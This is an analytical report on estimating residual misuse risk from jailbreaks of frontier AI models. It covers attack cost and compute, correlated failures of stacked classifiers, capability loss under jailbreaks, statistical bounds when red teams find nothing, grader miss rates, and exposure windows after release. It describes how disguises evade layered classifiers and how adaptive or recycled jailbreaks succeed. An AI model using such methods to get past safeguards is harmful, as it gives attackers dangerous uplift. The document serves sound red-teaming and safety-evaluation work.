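In the uplift model, the time needed to find a first universal jailbreak is a one-time delay. Seven hours is less than a working day, and in the earlier worked example, where attackers stop after 100 days, losing one day leaves about 99% of the unguarded uplift. If a novice needed 20 times as long as the expert, the delay would be 17.5 eight-hour days and about 78% of the uplift would remain. So a fortyfold increase in the time an expert needs reduces risk much less than fortyfold. Most of the protection has to come from novices never finding a jailbreak, bans that make attackers start again, and repairs that force them to find another, none of which the hours measure.

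### Dollars per jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaks and to compare companies under the same conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) broke publicly known attacks into 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. It drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand, choosing blocks that tend to work.

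The test had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals are technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and experts reviewed these. The other half state a harmful purpose more openly. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so each attack had to survive three stages, separately for each model and domain:

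1. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new goals.
3. It finally had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 goals in the domain, which made it a universal jailbreak.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and 18 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert-built attacks, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

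Dividing total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found gives a cost of about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the two models on which they found none, Timm and colleagues could give only a statistical lower bound of about $14,000.

#### What the price includes

An attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, so the technical report also estimates what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm the first one. This attacker tries combinations in random order, screens each on 8 goals, tests the survivors on 103 and stops at the first success:

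Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the screen, and *n* is the number of combinations. *W* is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. *R* is a correction that raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are close copies of one another, because they then exploit fewer separate weaknesses.

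Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of 1,000 combinations pass the screen, and 20 would pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per combination and works through 50 combinations, which costs about $64. If the working jailbreaks overlap enough that *R* is 2, the cost doubles. An attacker who skipped the screen would spend about eight times as much.

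In biology, no tested attack was universal for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini, so this method gives only the lower bound of about $14,000. In the other four domains, the cost ranges from $102 (chemistry) to $206 (cyber) for Grok, and from $307 (chemistry) to $581 (cyber) for Gemini. These costs are noticeably higher than the average spending per find. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for cyber on Grok, compared with the careful attacker's estimate of $206. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing prices across the two methods is badly misleading. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed a good deal but the order of the models stayed the same.

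The technical report's $58 figure covers any jailbreak that was universal in at least one of the five domains, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology. The report therefore doesn't support the announcement's broader claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain.

The biology result also needs care because the grading missed many real successes. Three automated graders all had to agree that an answer was a success. Compared with human labels on 600 examples, this procedure counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology it missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that truly worked on every biology goal would score about 67% and fail the 75% bar. The graders probably miss borderline answers more often than full ones, and ten expert-built attacks did pass in biology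 on the earlier Grok 4.3, so the bar could be met. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than a count of zero in cyber, where the graders missed 11% of real successes.

#### What the price leaves out

The dollar figure covers only model usage. It leaves out the attacker's time, the skill needed to build the toolkit, and the accounts banned for sending thousands of openly harmful requests, all of which would raise the real price for a newcomer. A developer could also make its model look more secure on this measure by charging more per token, without changing the safeguards.

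Other omissions make the estimated price too high. About 77% of the expert-built attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini the shares were 46% and 2%. Someone with that expertise would need only a couple of tries, so the price of a random search is high mostly because the search doesn't use it. The test also excluded attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues regard as potentially the most effective against strong defences but too expensive to run at this scale. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

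An attacker who can't get past Fable's safeguards may turn to another company's model with weaker ones. If that model is nearly as capable, much of the help was already available, so releasing Fable adds less uplift than one would expect from its capabilities. This doesn't reduce the total danger to the public, which comes from the other model instead.

### Computing per jailbreak

Dollar prices change whenever a company revises its price list, so Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. The count covers the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the judge that grades the answers. They plot the share of harmful requests answered against the average number of operations per request. Their main summary figure is the amount of computing at which the attack succeeds on half of the requests.

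One study tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack, each limited to ten attempts per request. One attack used a second model to improve the wording after each refusal. It succeeded on 99% of requests to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 97% of requests to the 7-billion version. Although these success rates are almost equal, reaching the halfway point took 15.5 trillion operations on the smaller model and 38.9 trillion on the larger.

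Tulu 3, an openly documented model, was hardest to break after the first stage of its assistant training. Two later stages improved the model in other ways but cut the computing needed by the most efficient attack from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion operations. A developer who tests the safeguards midway through training and releases a later version could therefore overestimate their strength.

Each step of an attack takes more computation on a larger model simply because the model is larger, which complicates this measure. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters increased the computation needed for the most compute-intensive attack twentyfold, but the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so much of the increase has nothing to do with how readily it refuses.

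Safety training can make a model more resistant to some attacks but less resistant to others. Extra safety training for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 increased the computation needed for the two lighter attacks. But the calculation-heavy attack, which never reached the halfway point on the ordinary version, reached it on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations. The paper's general claim that safety training makes attacks need more computation does not hold for that attack.

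The greatest limitation of using operation counts to estimate residual risk is that a lack of computing power rarely stops attackers. The heaviest runs took up to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request, which a would-be attacker can afford. Attackers may instead lack an idea that works, and the operation count doesn't measure how hard it is to find one. The tests also didn't include separate classifiers or account bans. The count becomes more informative when software does the searching with little human help, as seems increasingly likely, because the number of tries then determines both the cost of an attack and the chance of detection.

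### Can the miss rates of several layers be multiplied?

A developer with several safeguards may want to estimate their combined strength from tests of each one. If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and the model's refusal training fails on 10%, multiplying the two gives a combined failure rate of 1%. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack that defeats one safeguard is no more likely than any other attack to defeat the next.

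Suppose instead that 8% of attacks use a disguise that defeats both layers every time. Each layer still fails on 10% of attacks overall, so separate tests would give exactly the same results as before. But now about 8% of attacks get through both, eight times the estimate from multiplication. The general rule is:

Chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails on attacks that beat the first

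Testers need to know how often the second layer of safeguards fails against attacks that have already defeated the first, and they can measure this only by running the second layer on those attacks.

Even the correct average can mislead, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Anyone who discovers the disguise in this example will use it every time, and for that person the combined failure rate is 100%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a pattern much like this when they ran a collection of jailbreaks past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. Most were almost always blocked. An automated search that repeatedly probed the classifier produced attacks that evaded it on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model. An average over the whole collection would have made the classifier look strong. (Evasion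 here means only that the classifier did not block the exchange, and some of those exchanges may have ended in a refusal by the model.)

In some arrangements of layers, the miss rates don't multiply. In a two-stage system, a low-compute classifier screens all traffic, and a better classifier checks only what the screen passes on. Suppose the screen fails to pass on 5% of harmful exchanges and the better classifier misses 10% of those it receives. Then 5% escape at the screen and another 9.5% at the second stage, for a total of 14.5%. If both classifiers checked everything independently and either could block, only 0.5% would escape. Developers accept the two-stage arrangement because it uses less compute, and they compensate by making the screen very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to pass on about 5.5% of all traffic, roughly a hundred times the share the system finally refuses.

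Safeguards fail together less often when they work from different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifier scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. A probe that uses the model's internal activity agreed less closely with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier blocked more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This supports using different kinds of safeguard, but it doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates as if they failed independently. The researchers measured how similarly the classifiers rank exchanges, not how often both miss, and they trained all of them on similar data. The attackers also weren't trying to defeat the new combination.

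### Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

The uplift model assumes that attackers who get past the safeguards receive the same help as from the pre-mitigation model. If jailbreaks damage the answers, this assumption overstates the risk. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss and found that some jailbreaks lowered a model's accuracy by up to 91%. The loss had no clear relationship to how often an attack succeeded, and it was no smaller in more capable models.

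Jailbreaks also greatly reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Cunningham and colleagues measured 74.2% without a jailbreak, and 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that had evaded the 2025 classifiers. The questions have four possible answers, so the lowest score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers were more worried by the gap between the two attacks than reassured by the lost accuracy, because the gap suggested that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

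Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 with 28 jailbreaks, five science benchmarks and five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with its maximum allowance for reasoning, lost 7.7%. The automated search that evaded the classifiers so well reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%, and the versions that evaded the classifier best reduced it no more than the others did.

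The two papers' findings conflict on whether capability helps, possibly because the later one tested newer models, used mostly professional jailbreaks and searched harder for the best way to ask. The later paper also offers a plausible mechanism. Many jailbreaks disguise the text, and weak models lose accuracy because, unlike stronger models, they can't read it properly. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined, success at reading the disguised question correlated closely with success at answering it. The 2026 result deserves more weight for current frontier models, though its evidence all comes from one company's models.

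Jailbreaks can still reduce a model's performance, although Timm and colleagues describe this loss as having disappeared when they explain why they did not check whether jailbroken answers were correct. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the most reasoning-heavy benchmark and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model has to carry out a series of actions, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Cyberattackers depend heavily on this kind of work. The five main benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence of how a jailbreak affects the quality of a long set of written instructions.

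The same loss of accuracy may also hinder novice attackers more than experts. Sharma and colleagues argue that novices need reliable answers because they usually can't tell when a technical claim is wrong. A novice may spend weeks on a mistake that an expert can correct.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully degrading capability. In the uplift model, that means leaving P(t) at its pre-mitigation value and giving the safeguards credit only for delaying attackers. A developer who wants credit for degraded answers too would have to measure the degradation using the jailbreak that reduces capability least while still getting past the current safeguards, on tasks as long as the ones an attacker would need to complete.

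## What it shows when red teams find no universal jailbreak

When a red team finds no universal jailbreak, the result puts an upper limit on how common such jailbreaks can be. The limit depends on how many separate attacks the team tried and whether it would have recognised a success. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where small drug trials often end with no cases of the side effect doctors feared.

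### The rule of three

Suppose that a share *p* of all possible attacks would work, and that a tester picks *n* of them independently at random. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the highest *p* at which a run of nothing but failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* independent failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*.

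Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which matters for small samples. After seven failures, the exact bound is 35%, while the rule of three gives 43%. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial showed no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients it covered, and for how long.

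None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the upper bound on the share of attacks that are universal at 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible attacks, some 300,000 could be universal and this result would still not be very surprising.

That count is approximate because Timm and colleagues did not sample evenly from the whole space. They tested about 43 attacks from each of 23 core strategies. A core strategy is a way of presenting the harmful request, such as a technical manual with gaps for the model to fill. The bound for any one strategy is about 7%, so a strategy could work fairly often and still have had no successes in the test. The 300,000 might also be variations on a few ideas, which a developer could block with a few repairs.

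The 500 expert-built attacks that failed are not a random sample, so the rule of three can't be used to estimate how many attacks would work. Their failure may still be the stronger evidence, since many of them worked on Grok and Gemini.

Treating the upper bound as a best guess can overstate the true rate. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make these side effects look more common than they are. The true rate for Fable or Sol could be zero, although Davies describes the UK AI Security Institute's unbroken record of successful attacks, which suggests otherwise.

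### Where the $14,000 figure comes from

FAR.AI's estimate of an attacker's cost includes the term *n*/*W*, the number of combinations tested divided by the number expected to work. When none work, *W* is zero and the estimated cost is infinite, so Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3.0, the number from the rule of three. If 1,000 combinations were tested, the attacker would have to try 1,000/3.0, or about 334, on average.

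The published bound of $14,200 is the cost of running the full test on all 334 combinations, at about $42.50 each. Timm and colleagues do not give the average price of an attempt, but 103 attempts at 41 cents each would cost about that much. Their careful attacker, however, drops most combinations after the eight-goal screen. On a well-defended model almost nothing should pass the screen, so trying all 334 combinations would cost this attacker about $1,100.

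The published tables support this reconstruction. The bound is $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens, although screening makes Grok and Gemini several times cheaper to break. It is also $14,200 for Grok in biology, where attempts cost much less. FAR.AI's random search on Grok cost about $3,650 for at least 40,000 attempts, or at most about nine cents each. At that price, even the full test on 334 combinations would cost only about $3,100.

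At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker needs 334 tries on average, and many would need fewer. Timm and colleagues nevertheless interpret the resulting figure as a minimum. They are 95% confident that, if a jailbreak exists, an attacker must spend at least this much to find it. The table keeps their price of $42.50 per combination.

| Combinations tried | Chance of at least one success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
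| 17 | 5% | $720 |
| 100 | 26% | $4,250 |
| 231 | 50% | $9,800 |
| 334 | 63% | $14,200 |

At this rate, an attacker has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding within 100 tries. FAR.AI's result supports a weaker claim, that attackers who search at random with its toolkit would spend at least $14,200 *on average*. The amount that 95% of such attackers would exceed is about $720.

The difference matters when many people search. If 20 attackers each tried 17 random combinations, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%, and anyone who succeeded could post the jailbreak for the others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is worded more carefully than the technical report in one respect, because it says only that an attacker would "likely" need more than $14,000 to find a jailbreak "in this way".

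### From test hours to public use

The same reasoning applies to time spent searching. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on *r* of about 3/T per hour.

Suppose that a red team works for 3,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. The upper bound on the rate of finds is then one per 1,000 hours. After release, 100,000 people might each spend ten hours trying, or a million hours in total. At that rate they would make 1,000 finds, though many of these could be the same jailbreak. To lower the bound to one find in a million hours, the red team would need three million hours without a success. No bounty programme comes close to that. Even 4,720 hours without a find, the length of Anthropic's 2025 bounty, would be compatible with more than 600 finds in a million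 hours.

The rate is unlikely to be constant, or the same for testers and the public. Most members of the public know less about jailbreaking than a professional red-teamer, which would make their rate lower. But a large public includes people with ideas no tester had, and attackers can learn from each failure, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks could not do. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three of Anthropic's models, including Fable 5, and concluded that attackers who adapt remain a credible threat. The strongest adaptive search got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 6.1% of requests, while fixed disguises almost always failed. These were answers to individual requests, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak, but they suggest that a bound from fixed attacks shouldn't be applied to attackers who adapt.

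#### Learning from near misses

A count of successes doesn't show that some failed requests came much closer to working than others. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the request's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a small set of requests, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

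The forecast relies on a pattern common in extreme values. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *p* falls by about the same fraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is one in a million when *n* is 100 and one in 10,000 when *n* is 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in *n* bring it to 4.1, so the most effective of 100,000 requests would get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. A tester who sent 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly see only refusals.

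Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for whether the model gives useful help. The method also assumes that the public's requests resemble the testers' and that attackers don't adapt.

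An attacker can also send the same request many times, and models that look equally safe on one try can then differ enormously. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of success on each try, a model will have answered nearly all of them after 1,000 tries per request. A model that always answers one request in 100 and never answers the others also scores 1% on a single try, but it stays at 1% however often the attacker repeats the requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the chance of success varies between requests. Its method used 100 samples to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error 86% smaller than a baseline method's.

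### Searches that stop before they succeed

A total of 3,000 hours doesn't show how long each person kept trying. If 20 testers each worked for 150 hours and found nothing, the exact upper bound is that 14% of similar testers could succeed within 150 hours. If 300 testers each worked for ten hours and found nothing, the bound is 1% within ten hours. Both results fit the same hourly success rate, but neither provides evidence about what happens after the testers stop. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for biology, where attackers who persist for a year or more account for most of the expected harm. Anthropic's 2025 bounty averaged less than 12 hours per person invited.

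*Survival analysis* can combine results from testers who succeed and testers who stop early. Each time someone succeeds, the *Kaplan–Meier* method calculates what share of the people still searching did not. Multiplying the shares up to a given time gives the estimated chance that a search has found nothing by then. People who stop without success count only until they stop.

The following example has six invented testers:

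| Hour | What happens | Testers still searching just before | Estimated chance of no find so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One succeeds | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | One gives up | 5 | 83% |
| 30 | One succeeds | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 40 | One gives up | 3 | 63% |
| 50 | One succeeds | 2 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |
| 60 | One gives up | 1 | 31% |

Three of the six testers succeeded, but the estimated chance of success within 50 hours is 69%, because two of the others left before reaching 50 hours. The three who succeeded took 30 hours on average. Treating that as the typical time to a jailbreak would underestimate the safeguards, because it ignores the testers who failed.

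The method assumes that people who give up would have done as well as those who carry on. But testers more often quit because they have run out of ideas, in which case the curve overstates how quickly people find jailbreaks. If nobody succeeds, the curve stays at 100% until the last tester leaves, so the rule of three is still necessary.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, drew Kaplan–Meier curves for AI agents, counting attack plans instead of hours. Their automated attacker tried up to ten plans for each harmful task and stopped at the first success. A success meant completing one harmful task, which is far short of a universal jailbreak. They summarised each curve by the area under the share of tasks broken so far, which is larger when successes come early. This distinguishes a model broken by the first plan from one broken by the tenth, even if both end with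 the same attack success rate. All their unsuccessful searches stopped at the same limit, so the curves equal the plain share of tasks broken after each plan. Kaplan–Meier makes a difference with human testers, who stop at different times.

Survival methods can also compare groups of attackers. For the open model Qwen3-Next, Talokar and colleagues estimated that the rate of success per plan in Telugu was between 44% and 74% of the rate in English. A developer could use the same method to compare novices with experts, and so measure how much longer novices take instead of guessing.

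### Estimating what nobody has found yet

To estimate how much remains undiscovered, a red team that has found some jailbreaks can divide the number that testers reported exactly once by the total number of reports. This is the *Good–Turing* estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose that testers submit 40 reports of successful jailbreaks, describing nine different jailbreaks. Testers reported four of these 15, 10, 6 and 4 times, and the other five once each. Exactly five of the 40 reports would therefore have been new to someone who had only the other 39. The estimate is 5/40, so the next report has about a 12.5% chance of describing a new jailbreak.

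If the 40 reports came from 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next *attempt* reveals a new jailbreak is about 5/10,000, or 0.05%. This number is more useful for estimating residual risk because it also counts failed attempts. It is roughly the success rate that would remain if the developer fixed all nine known jailbreaks without creating new weaknesses.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend this estimate for deciding when to release software. They call it a conservative upper bound because some defects reported once are already known and just uncommon. However, it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of runs, so a developer relying on a single estimate could easily have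 understated the risk.

Good–Turing is no use when a red team finds nothing. Its estimate depends on how many jailbreaks were reported exactly once, so it is zero after ten attempts and after ten million. The rule of three gives upper bounds of about 26% (in its exact form) after ten attempts and 0.00003% after ten million.

#### Variants and testers

The result also depends on what counts as a different jailbreak. If the five single reports in the example were all versions of one role-play trick, a developer might group them. No jailbreak would then have exactly one report, and the estimate would drop from 12.5% to zero. If every difference in wording counted, all 40 reports would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports the same effect in data from wearable sensors, where dividing 14 activities into 78 finer categories greatly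 increased the estimated share of situations with too little data.

*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the method to finds that are similar but not identical. The extended method estimates how likely the next find is to resemble one that testers have seen a given number of times, but not how likely it is to be unlike anything seen before, which is what a developer would most like to know.

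The rule of three can also give too low a bound when queries aren't independent, and human testers often send many small variations of one idea. Similar attacks don't cause this problem in a truly random sample, because each draw is still independent. If 100,000 failed queries contain only 1,000 distinct ideas, with 100 versions of each, the bound on the share of ideas that work is closer to 0.3% than to 0.003%.

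Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas require reports from people who represent the eventual users. They contrast this with automated software testing, where the same calculation estimates only what the testing program would find next. An automated red team has the same limitation. Its Good–Turing estimate can help decide when to stop that search, but an attacker using other methods may face quite different odds. Paid experts are not a random sample of attackers either. For release decisions, the estimate is probably most useful as a warning. If a large share of the latest reports are new, the red team has stopped too soon.

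### When the grader misses a success

All of these estimates assume that graders recognise every successful jailbreak. If a grader catches only a share *d* of successes, *n* apparent failures provide about as much evidence as n × d real ones, and the upper bound rises to 3/(n × d). If FAR.AI's graders missed whole jailbreaks as often as they missed single successful answers (23.6%), the bound for Fable and Sol would rise from 0.3% to 0.39%.

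The correction should be larger, because missed answers can push a working jailbreak below the 75% bar. If a jailbreak works on 90% of the goals and the graders miss 23.6% of its successes at random, it scores about 69% on average and reaches the bar about 15% of the time. For jailbreaks of this strength, *d* is therefore about 0.15 and the upper bound is about 2%.

The 23.6% figure may be too low. Of the 600 answers that people checked, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI balanced these between answers the graders had accepted and ones they had rejected. People judged 58 of the 206 rejected answers (28%) to be real successes. In a full test, graders may reject far more answers than they accept. If they accepted only one in ten and 28% of the rejected answers were real successes, they would miss about 72% of all successes.

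These numbers may not apply to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For well-defended models, FAR.AI checked 100 random answers each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers initially marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successes that the graders had missed, but they reversed all five labels when they reviewed the answers again without seeing the earlier verdicts. That left no real successes from either model, so FAR.AI could not estimate what share of successes the graders miss. The check was also too small to reliably find a rare jailbreak. If one attack in 1,000 were universal, a random sample of 100 answers would have less than a 10% chance of including an answer to that attack.

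Graders can also make the opposite mistake and count a failed attempt as a success. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes simple scorers that search for phrases typical of a compliant answer. They catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, these scorers will flag 45 of them along with 285 failures, so about six of every seven reported jailbreaks are false. FAR.AI's graders make this mistake only 2.3% of the time, and scattered errors at that rate would almost never add up to the 54 successes out of 72 required for a universal jailbreak.

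To measure how often the grader misses successful jailbreaks of a well-defended model, a developer could have the helpful-only version write harmful answers and mix them with ordinary refusals before grading. Some of the harmful answers should use the codes and indirect wording that jailbreaks often produce, because a grader that recognises a plain answer may still miss a disguised one.

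## Jailbreaks after release: discovery, severity and repair

After release, far more people look for jailbreaks than any red team could include, and some will find ones the testers missed. Residual risk then depends on how often someone finds a new jailbreak, how long it keeps working and how much of the gated capability it unlocks.

### How finds accumulate

Software engineers have long estimated how many bugs remain in a program by fitting a curve to the finds so far. A classic choice is the Goel–Okumoto curve:

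m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here *m(t)* is the expected number of faults that people have found by time *t*, *a* is the number present at release, and *b* is the monthly rate at which people find each remaining fault. The expected number of faults found per month is *b* × (*a* − *m*), which falls as fewer faults remain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 20 jailbreaks at release and that *b* is 0.1 a month. People find about two a month at first. After a year they have found 14 and are finding only 0.6 a month, so the developer might reasonably think the worst is over.

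Early data can't support that conclusion. If the model had 200 jailbreaks and *b* were 0.01, the discovery rate would also start at two a month. After three months, the expected number of discoveries would be 5.2 in the first case and 5.9 in the second, which is far too small a difference to notice. But about 15 jailbreaks would remain undiscovered in the first case and 194 in the second.

The curve is also valid only if the number of faults is fixed, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June 2026 and had loosened its biology classifier by August, and any such change can block some jailbreaks and make others possible. Attackers also invent methods that nobody knew at release. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails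 can stop every adversarial prompt. Jailbreaks may therefore never run out, though they could become very hard to find.

It is also doubtful that repair is perfect, meaning that the developer fixes each fault on discovery, completely and without creating new ones. The usual fix for a jailbreak is a retrained classifier, which may still miss a reworded version. In ordinary software, a repair can also expose bugs that nobody could reach before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that these bugs can't affect more users than the original bug did, because users have to get past the point where it occurred to reach them. This is less reassuring for jailbreaks, because an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, so a repair can push more people toward the jailbreaks that remain.

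Even an accurate count of jailbreaks would be of limited use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that ten bugs in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Similarly, ten narrow jailbreaks may matter less than one universal one. The count also includes only the jailbreaks people report, so the curve flattens if they keep finding them but stop reporting them.

### The exposed share of the year

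A developer who can't count the stock can instead estimate how often a new universal jailbreak becomes usable and how long it lasts. Let λ be the number that become usable each year. Let *d* be the average *exposure window*, the time from when attackers can use a jailbreak until someone closes it, measured in years. The share of the year in which at least one universal jailbreak is open is then:

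Exposed share = 1 − e^(−λd)

This follows from considering a day picked at random. If every window lasts *d*, a jailbreak is open on that day only if it became usable within the preceding period of length *d*. On average, λ*d* jailbreaks become usable in a period of that length. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that none did is e^(−λd), so the exposed share is 1 − e^(−λd). The result also holds when windows vary in length, as long as their average is *d*.

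With four universal jailbreaks a year, each usable for 15 days, λ*d* is 4 × 15/365, or 0.164, and the exposed share is about 15%. Cutting the window to 7.5 days reduces the share to about 8%. Other combinations give:

| Universal jailbreaks per year | Open 7.5 days each | Open 15 days each | Open 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 15% | 63% |
| 12 | 22% | 39% | 95% |
| 52 | 66% | 88% | Nearly 100% |

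Only the product of λ and *d* matters, so a developer facing three times as many jailbreaks must close them three times as fast to stay in the same position.

In the earlier worked example, a model without safeguards caused 800 units of uplift a year, and safeguards that doubled the time per request cut this to 300. If every attacker could use each universal jailbreak while it was open, a 15% exposed share would raise the residual risk to 375, and an 8% share to 340. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for a jailbreak that only one group knows about, because everyone else still faces the full safeguards.

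The average window can be much longer than the developer's repair time, because it starts before anyone reports the jailbreak. Suppose that three of the year's four jailbreaks are reported immediately and repaired in five days, while one group uses the fourth in secret for 90 days. The exposed share would be 4% with only the three reported jailbreaks, but it is 25% with the secret one included. A developer who measured only the time from report to repair would miss most of the exposure.

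The exposed share is also a poor guide to whether any single window is long enough for an attack. *Harm latency* is how long an attacker needs the model's help before serious harm can follow. Suppose it is 60 days, windows last 15 days on average, and an open window has the same chance of closing each day. About 1.8% of windows would then last 60 days or more. If the average fell to 7.5 days, only 0.03% would. Halving the average window therefore roughly halves the exposed share but makes windows this long more than 50 times rarer. Attackers can partly get around this by saving up their questions or moving from one jailbreak to the next. In cybersecurity, where harm may follow within a day or two, even a short window may be long enough.

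### Old jailbreaks, automated search and hoarding

Some jailbreaks also work on later models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on every request without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

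Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could still add a classifier. It can't add one to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. After the first public universal jailbreak, the exposure window for those copies never closes, and the exposed share stays at 100%.

Jailbreaks also spread through products. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such a tool don't need to find or understand a jailbreak. If the seller replaces each jailbreak that Anthropic closes, customers may hardly notice the repair.

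Automated search is likely to raise the discovery rate, λ. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack that needs no access to a model's weights. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, this began a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. If criminals automate their searches equally well, estimates of λ based on human testers will be too low.

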